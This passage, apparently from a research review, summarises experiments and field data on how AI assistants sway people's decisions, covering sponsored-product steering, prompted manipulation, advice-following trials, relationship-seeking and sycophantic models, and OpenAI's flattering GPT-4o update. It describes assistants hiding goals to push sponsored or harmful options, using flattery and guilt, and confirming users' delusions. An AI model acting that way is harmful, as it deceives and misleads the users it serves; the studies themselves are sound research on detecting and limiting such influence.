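When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intentions, 14.6% of people reported bias. About one in ten reported it with the search engine or the neutral chat, which only moved sponsored books to the front, so hidden persuasion raised few extra suspicions. But the assistant also personalised its arguments less and described the alternatives more fully, and the share choosing a sponsored book was 20.5 points lower than with open persuasion. An operator that wants to avoid suspicion may therefore have to accept fewer sales, though it would still sell far more sponsored books than by placement alone.

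Werner and colleagues found much more awareness, with 61% of participants noticing that the assistant was trying to influence them. But they had told everyone beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and they paid a bonus for correct answers about the steering. The assistant also discussed only two books. People who noticed the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the promoted book.

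### Hidden goals in money, health and personal problems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about either purchases or personal problems such as conflicts. Each decision had four options. The researchers considered one best and the other three harmful, such as buying a product that far exceeded the person's needs or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants, and rated them again.

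| Change after the conversation | Assistant meant to help | Assistant with a hidden goal | Hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

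The tactics, which included flattery, guilt and false urgency, had no detectable effect beyond that of the hidden goal. At least three quarters of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. The helpful assistant did little to improve purchase decisions, since it moved about as many people toward harmful purchases as toward the best one. The paper's abstract gives different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal.

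Google DeepMind researchers ran a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In these, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some talked to one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, both of which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and the other not to invent information or deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

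The next table covers people who initially leaned the other way, and gives the share who changed sides.

| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

As with purchases, a hidden goal alone had a large effect on choices between the funds, and the tactics added little. They clearly affected how many people changed sides only with supplements. In the policy conversations, the AI used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to and 8.8% otherwise, but it was about equally persuasive either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change of opinion. A developer who screened conversations for such tactics could therefore miss much of the AI's influence.

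The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to biased written information. The conversation's total influence, compared with no information at all, could be larger. One fund was safe and the other was risky, and either could suit a given investor, so switching from one to the other wasn't necessarily a mistake. The funds and supplements were fictional, so people had little to base their decisions on except what they were told.

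Participants' impressions of the AI did little to protect them from its influence. They rated how strongly they agreed that the AI's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In the fund experiments, where the AI was most effective, the average was 3.8 out of 5, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate them. For supplements, where it had the least influence, the average was below 3. The AI also seemed more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements, possibly because of its built-in safeguards on health topics.

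### How much the artificial settings matter

Low stakes are a serious limitation of these experiments. The choices were hypothetical in the studies by Werner and colleagues and by Sabour and colleagues, and in the fund experiment a wrong choice cost participants pennies. People choosing a pension or a mortgage might compare several sources or ask a friend. But they make many purchases as casually as these participants chose. An e-book is cheap in real life too, and a company could profit from steering millions of such choices even if each customer lost very little.

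Another objection is that researchers told the assistants to steer users, so the experiments can't show how often assistants do so without such instructions. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its studies as simulated misuse, in which researchers explicitly prompted the AI to manipulate people. The objection matters less if the worry is about operators, since a shop that wants to sell sponsored books can write the same instructions. Some of today's chatbots carry advertising (see "Records and surveys of real use"), but an advert next to an answer is different from an assistant that argues for the product.

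Gentler instructions may be enough to make some models favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator gently encouraged it, but a mild instruction changed no choices in Li's simulation. The two tests used different models and instructions, and neither involved real customers. *Just Ask for a Table* also found that a short extra request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, users would only think to make such a request if they suspected steering, and most people in the e-book experiment didn't.

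All of these experiments also used single, short conversations with an unfamiliar assistant. Salvi and colleagues note that someone who has had good advice from an assistant for months might follow it more readily, but that she might also notice after a few disappointing purchases that it always recommends the same publisher.

### The same persuasion in the user's interest

The chatbots persuaded people to choose the better fund as well as the worse one. People for whom fund A was better gained the most. Only 28.1% of them chose it without advice, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted it and 85.6% when the bank's chatbot did. Most of them would have chosen the wrong fund if the assistant had been unable to persuade them.

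Whether people should want such an assistant depends on how often its goal matches theirs. If the neutral chatbot promotes the better fund in a share *q* of cases, the percentage of people who choose well is

$$87.2\,q + 34.4\,(1-q)$$

This exceeds the 63.7% who choose well without advice only when *q* is above about 0.55. A chatbot that promoted whichever fund paid the higher commission would therefore do slight harm if that fund was the better one half the time, and considerable harm if high commissions usually came with high fees. The calculation counts all mistakes equally and assumes that people respond the same way whatever the mix of good and bad advice.

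Users were only slightly less satisfied when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest reviewing an assistant's advice when its ratings are unusually low. They also propose a more direct safeguard for financial products. If two products offer the same benefits but one always leaves the customer with less money, a firm should document why the worse one suits a particular customer before recommending it. A regulator could check this without knowing the assistant's instructions or whether the customer felt misled. The rule would not work for novels, because nobody can show that *Norwegian Wood* is worse than *Kafka on the Shore* for every reader.

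## Trials that follow users for days or weeks

Most of the experiments described so far ended within about an hour, so they recorded what people chose or intended but not what they did later. If an assistant advises a woman to phone the sister she has fallen out with, a short experiment can record whether she intends to. Researchers have to contact her again to learn whether she did and whether it helped. If she talks to the assistant every day, they can also see whether she follows its advice more readily over time or loses interest in it.

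### One conversation and a follow-up

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested what people do after a single conversation. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, control group discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

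The eight groups covered every combination of three changes to the chatbot's instructions: stressing safety, asking for concrete steps, and including personal information such as the participant's age and questionnaire answers. Only the personal information clearly affected how many people followed the advice.

| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal problem, all eight groups | 75.6% |
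| Personal problem, chatbot without personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, chatbot with personal information | 77.7% |
| Hobby or interest | 59.5% |

The gain from personal information is small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 8 percentage points. Personal facts had a much larger, 24-point effect on stock rankings in the single-session experiment by Rahman and colleagues, although changing a ranking takes less effort than changing a habit.

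People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. An AI judge rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the chatbot's main suggestions were, and more than 60% of people followed even the suggestions with the highest ratings. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust how much they rely on advice to its possible consequences. But most of these people probably had no safety reason to refuse. The researchers found only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before participants saw them. The trial can't show how people would respond to harmful advice.

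### Self-reports and the hobby group

Participants may have misremembered what they did, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. "Following the advice" could also mean anything from going to bed early once to changing jobs. Some participants would have done the same thing without the chatbot, though one result suggests that this doesn't fully explain why people followed the advice. They were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which they were presumably less likely to have planned already.

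The hobby group gives some idea of how much such problems matter. Its chatbot offered suggestions without being told to give advice, and 59.5% of people said they had followed them. The 16-point difference between this group and the others also doesn't isolate the chatbot's influence on personal decisions, because someone who sleeps badly has more reason to try a suggestion than someone who hears about a new board game, and the chatbots that discussed personal problems gave more advice.

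Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02 on the trial's well-being scale, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People whose chatbot had personal information were slightly better off than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better off than the hobby group.

This doesn't show that the advice was useless. Suppose that following personal advice raises well-being by *p* and following hobby advice raises it by *h*. Leaving aside any effect of the conversation itself, the expected difference between the groups is

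$$0.756\,p - 0.595\,h$$

If following either kind of advice raises well-being by 0.2, the two groups would differ by only 0.03, which is within the trial's interval. If following personal advice raises it by 0.2 and following hobby advice does nothing, they would differ by 0.15, well outside the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that following personal advice didn't help much more than following tips about a hobby, but both could have helped. A third group that talked to no chatbot would have shown whether they did.

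In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. That may be because the advice worked, or because people who are ready to change something in their lives tend both to follow advice and to feel better.

### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when people ask for advice repeatedly. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, covering topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. For one group, the chatbot started afresh each day. For the memory group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations. For the survey group, it received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire about their personality, values, recent life events and hobbies.

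In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. They also agreed more with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". Without personalisation, agreement rose by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale between the first day and the last. People stated this intention straight after the chat, and the researchers didn't check whether they acted on the advice.

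Everyone had five conversations, so the trial has no comparison group for the effect of repetition. If everyone discussed the topics in the same order, the later topics could account for some of the increase. The analysis also excluded the tenth of participants who dropped out, and they may have been the ones who didn't come to like the chatbot.

Personalisation made people less willing to act on the advice at first, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had roughly halved. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it presumptuous when a chatbot they have just started using seems to know them. But this can't explain the memory group's reluctance, because that group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbots in both groups also had extra instructions on how to personalise,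 which may have made the advice less appealing.

On the last day, participants took a test of overreliance. They had to list up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip and expected a payment for each valid one, with a bonus if all were valid. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them sensible, such as resetting a router, and half supposedly impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people without one. (The researchers' list of impossible uses is a little harsh, since a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle.)

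In an exploratory analysis, the memory group accepted on average about 0.5 more of the ten sensible suggestions than the group without personalisation (p = 0.027). This could easily be chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes and didn't correct the exploratory ones for multiple comparisons. Even a real effect wouldn't be overreliance, since those suggestions were right. The assistant also gave everyone the same prepared suggestions, so the test can show at most whether a relationship built over one kind of advice carries over to another kind, not whether people accept bad advice about their relationships.

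After five days, the group without personalisation and the memory group were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. The survey group's comfort did not fall, and it ended up 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the group without personalisation, on a seven-point scale, and perhaps more comfortable with friends too. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a friend and so competes with real ones. They didn't test this. Every group used a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

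### A month with an assistant that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an assistant tried to build a relationship with users. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences, and shows interest in the user's life. At the other extreme, a relationship-avoiding assistant is cold and formal.

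To control the dose, the researchers changed the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a list *v*, called a steering vector, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers *h* partway through its calculations:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier λ controls how strongly the model, Llama-3.1-70B, is steered. It took five values from −1 (most distant) to 1 (most relationship-seeking), and at 0 the model behaved as usual. In simulated conversations, users rarely succeeded in getting a steered model to change its manner, but models that had only written instructions changed easily when asked.

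The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five doses and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. Participants talked to their assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
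|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the assistant was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the assistant was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

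A moderate dose (λ = 0.5) had the strongest effects on appeal and attachment, and the highest dose put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 existing models on the same behaviour and found that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28. Users of ordinary assistants may therefore have been receiving a dose fairly close to the one with the strongest effects.

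The reliance score combines two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. The increase of 2.7 points could therefore mean that people followed more advice, wanted more conversations, or both. Reliance varied more with the topic of conversation. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy, and the difference grew over the month.

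The improvement in mood from relationship-seeking shrank with repeated use. After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social connection. Emotional health was slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) among people who had discussed emotional topics than among those who had debated policy.

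Kirk and colleagues argue that people came to want the assistant more while liking it less. They classified 23% of participants as fitting this pattern, but about a quarter would fit it if the changes were random, because the classification has four categories, based on whether people's liking rose or fell and whether their sadness at parting rose or fell. The difference between doses of relationship-seeking is better evidence. Relationship-seeking raised the odds of this pattern by 28%, or about one extra person in every 23.

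Steering the model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Sycophancy may therefore account for some of these effects, but the trial can't separate its influence from that of relationship-seeking.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, separated sycophancy from tone. They had 1,364 people in the United States either talk to one of three versions of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks or use no assistant. One version agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user, but all three had the same instructions about tone. Participants discussed questionable plans of their own, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

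Unlike the single-session experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which compared approval only with disapproval, this trial included a neutral assistant. People who used the sycophantic assistant were more willing to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one. Their preference for friends and family over the assistant as a source of personal advice was also weaker, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Well-being did not differ among users of the three assistants.

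### Effects that grow and effects that fade

The three trials with repeated conversations disagree about what repetition does.

| Measure | Akbulut and colleagues (5 days) | Ibrahim and colleagues (3 weeks) | Kirk and colleagues (4 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to or understood by the assistant | Rose | Rose with the sycophantic and neutral assistants | Fell |
| Acting on advice | Intention rose | Intention did not rise | Reliance grew for emotional topics relative to policy |
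| Usefulness or helpfulness | Rose | Did not rise | Roughly stable |

People's opinion of an assistant may improve in the first few days and then level off, which would fit the difference between the first two columns for advice. It wouldn't explain why users came to feel more understood in one of the longer trials and less understood in the other. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and any of these could have caused the differences in results. So the trials don't support a general claim that people rely on assistants more the longer they use them.

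Single-session results seem to be a fair guide to some effects but not others. The sycophantic assistant's advantage appeared early and lasted for three weeks. But measuring how engaging people found a relationship-seeking assistant after one conversation would have overestimated its advantage almost threefold. Some effects also appeared only with repetition. In a separate trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had one session and then no contact for a month, and relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on whether they wanted AI companionship later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

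### Measuring decision quality over months

None of these trials measured whether people made better decisions. Two other trials show how researchers could measure this, though they tested access to an assistant rather than its conversational skill.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used hospital records instead of self-reports. In a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, they randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. In later months, the fall in prescriptions faded, but some of the extra testing remained.

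Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot. If access made no difference to the rest, the effect on prescriptions among users was about 4.6 / 0.17 = 27 points. The average effect in such trials is proportional to the share *u* of people who use the assistant, so the number of participants needed to detect it grows with 1/*u*². At 17%, a trial needs about 35 times as many people as one in which everybody uses the assistant.

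Even with good records, Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been for unnecessary antibiotics and others for medicines that patients needed.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month trial in which some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs received a business adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they carried out. Like Ana and Ben in the first section, they may have differed in how well they could tell good advice from bad.

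A trial of conversational skill could combine these methods. Suppose researchers follow people for six months as they make ordinary financial decisions, such as choosing a savings account, an insurance policy or a phone contract. They randomly assign each person a plain assistant, one that asks questions and adapts, or no assistant. Before each decision, participants record what matters to them. They also record what they would choose alone, but only in a random half of cases, because writing down a first choice may change the decision. Financial advisers who don't know which assistant gave the advice then judge it against the participants' aims. The researchers use bank records to see what people did, and can compare the cost with that of the other options available at the time.

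The researchers would also need some wrong advice, either the assistant's own mistakes or harmless ones they plant, to distinguish appropriate reliance from compliance. They could then track how often users follow right and wrong advice each month to see whether users learn when to follow the assistant. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that even studies of repeated use tend to examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason without it. The researchers could test that ability by having users make a few decisions without the assistant at the start and end of the trial.

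Developers replace their models often, so the assistant might be out of date before such a trial ended. Researchers could keep one version throughout, which makes the results easier to interpret, or let it change as it would for real users. If they let it change, they would have to give every group the same update on the same day, or they couldn't tell the effect of better conversation from that of a better model.

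## Records and surveys of real use

In the trials described so far, researchers chose the assistant and usually the task. Surveys and records of real conversations cover people who decided for themselves when to consult an assistant and what to ask. They give some idea of how common a behaviour is outside the laboratory, but they rarely show what caused it, because nobody assigned these people an assistant at random.

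### What people say about trust

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Almost 93% had used a chatbot, and 73% of those did so at least weekly. These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because the sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for online studies. The paper cites a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which found that 58% had used a chatbot and 35% did so weekly.

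Among weekly users, 91% used chatbots at least occasionally for practical tasks such as writing and looking up facts, and 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions.

The researchers also asked how far people trusted the information chatbots gave on six topics.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
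|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Survey respondents trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts and online search on every topic, but more than newspapers, television and social media. The odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times as high among weekly users as among everyone else. A single survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them use them more.

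How much people say they trust chatbots on a topic is a poor predictor of whether they ask about it. People trusted chatbots least on relationships, yet almost a third of weekly users turned to them for personal support. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most participants who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although the researchers had assigned them the conversation. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over one they trust more but can't reach as easily.

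Three quarters of weekly users never changed the chatbot's tone settings, so most get the degree of friendliness the developer chose.

### How often users question an answer

Surveys can't show whether people question particular answers, so Biswas and Lin looked at what users wrote after receiving an answer, in conversations the users had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. In the researchers' example, an assistant says that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking the answer. A user who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging it, whether or not she is right. A user who carries on without doing either counts as accepting it.

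A language model sorted the replies into these categories. The researchers excluded replies that didn't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of those.

This figure leaves out the last answer in a conversation if the user didn't reply to it, although the user may have acted on that answer. If each of the 98,007 conversations had ended with one more checkable answer, which the user accepted, the rate would fall to about 23%. On the other hand, users may have looked up some of the answers they seemed to accept. Nobody assessed which answers were correct, so the study can't show whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

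Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations with this much questioning were most common in technical help (14.0%) and least common in writing (5.2%), perhaps because a program that crashes gives the user an immediate reason to object.

The next table shows how some features of an answer related to the user's reply, after adjusting for the opening topic, the length of the answer and other factors. For example, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when an answer expressed uncertainty.

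| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | +10% | +4% |
| Mentioned research, experts or reports | +18% | +7% |
| Suggested checking or seeking confirmation | +23% | +24% |
| Refused some or all of the request | +83% | +109% |

These differences don't show that the wording caused users to question the answers. An assistant is more likely to express doubt about a hard question, and users might have questioned the answer anyway. The features also barely helped predict what a user would do. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on them scored 0.55, while predictions based on the opening topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59.

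Users often had no source to check. About 32% of answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap may be smaller, because the software that detected these mentions made errors and the saved conversations don't always include links that users saw.

Biswas and Lin didn't examine warmth, personalisation or clarifying questions. Zheng and colleagues found that participants checked less after answering an assistant's questions, and Biswas and Lin's method could help test whether this also happens in ordinary use. Researchers could compare how often users query an answer when the assistant has asked about their preferences and when it hasn't, though the tasks in the two groups would probably differ.

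### When users hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which an assistant could lead people to beliefs or choices they might regret. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used Claude models to classify and summarise the conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

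They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a user asks Claude to write to the sister she has fallen out with. A draft that expresses what she wants to say saves her some time, but if she sends one that is much colder than she would want to be, her action doesn't fit her values. She might reply "perfect" to either draft, so a researcher who reads the conversation often can't tell which kind she received.

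For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such harm, which they called "disempowerment potential". They rated each of three kinds as absent, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs of actual harm |
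|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were rare, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them.

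A rate per conversation is also not a rate per person. Suppose everyone has 300 conversations a year. If the severe cases were spread at random, the share of people with at least one in a year would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.00076)^{300} \approx 20\%$$

The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the potentially harmful conversations were spread across many users or concentrated among a few vulnerable ones. If they were concentrated, far fewer people would be affected, but those people would have such conversations repeatedly. Concentration is more likely, because potential for harm was more common when users showed signs of distress, emotional attachment or dependence on Claude.

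The rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a loose standard for a four-level scale. If the model had wrongly rated just one conversation in 3,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up more than two fifths of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because an initial filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that the researchers wanted to find. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other models may behave differently.

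### Scripts and verdicts

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. People in the UK survey trusted chatbots least on relationships. The two studies covered different people, so those who hand relationship decisions to Claude may trust it more than the average person does.

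In some of these conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users came back dozens of times for the next message and often accepted the wording with few or no changes. In other conversations, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, although it had heard only the user's side. Users often asked for such verdicts and rarely disputed them.

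When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of sycophancy, but some users went much further than the participants in those experiments. As Claude kept agreeing, these users developed increasingly elaborate stories about being watched or having a divine mission.

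In one group of about 50 conversations, users came back to report that they had sent messages Claude had drafted or helped with, and many had regretted it immediately. Summaries of these conversations include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study can't show how often sending such messages was a mistake, because nobody knows how many other people were pleased with theirs, or regretted them without telling Claude. It also can't show whether these users would have written something better themselves.

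### Why good ratings can be a bad sign

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. This was true of all three kinds of harm they considered.

When conversations showed signs of actual harm, ratings were below average if users had acted against their values, but above average if they had adopted a false belief. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy is grateful to the assistant for confirming it. Ratings can therefore miss harms that users don't recognise.

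The ratings don't prove that people prefer such replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Training also doesn't necessarily reward such replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts which replies people will prefer, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers. The replies it picked were harmful about as often as replies picked at random, so using the model neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it.

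Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before that rise, but the increase took several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 100 conversations about faulty answers and 5 about personal crises. If a better model halves the number about faulty answers, the share about crises rises from 4.8% to 9.1%, even though the crisis conversations are the same. The researchers found increases within the riskiest subjects as well, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation, but the people who left ratings within each subject could have changed.

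### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

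A simplified example shows how harmless-looking changes can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

where *P* is the main reward signal, *U* is a signal that favours agreeable replies, and *w* is the weight on *U*. A candid reply scores 0.8 on *P* and 0.5 on *U*, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on *U* | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
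|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 0.2 to the weight, the candid reply stays ahead with either change alone, but flattery becomes the better strategy with both. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish its own.

OpenAI's tests before the release also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. It then gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. This comparison was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to cause the sycophancy.

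Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The company had earlier said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

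This is the clearest case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used assistant, which Williams and colleagues had shown could happen with simulated users. But OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and it didn't report testing whether the sycophancy disappeared without the ratings signal. It also didn't report what users did with the advice. Some may have quit a job or ended a friendship because of it, and others may only have been embarrassed by the praise.

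### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults see the adverts on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan.

OpenAI says that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the adverts run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't shape or reorder the model's replies. This is very different from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which the assistants persuaded most users to choose a sponsored e-book.

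| | Persuasive assistant in the e-book experiment | Adverts in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the product appears | In the assistant's recommendation | In a labelled advert, usually below the answer |
| What the assistant knows | Which books are sponsored | Nothing about the advert, unless the user shares it |
| Who makes the case for the product | The assistant, in words chosen for that user | The advertiser |
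| How the system chooses the product | At random from five good matches | By relevance, advertisers' bids and other factors |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, that experiment is a poor guide to how strongly these adverts affect people. But although the adverts are kept out of the answers, they still depend on the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. If users have personalised adverts switched on, the system can also use past chats and memory. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers or place adverts near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

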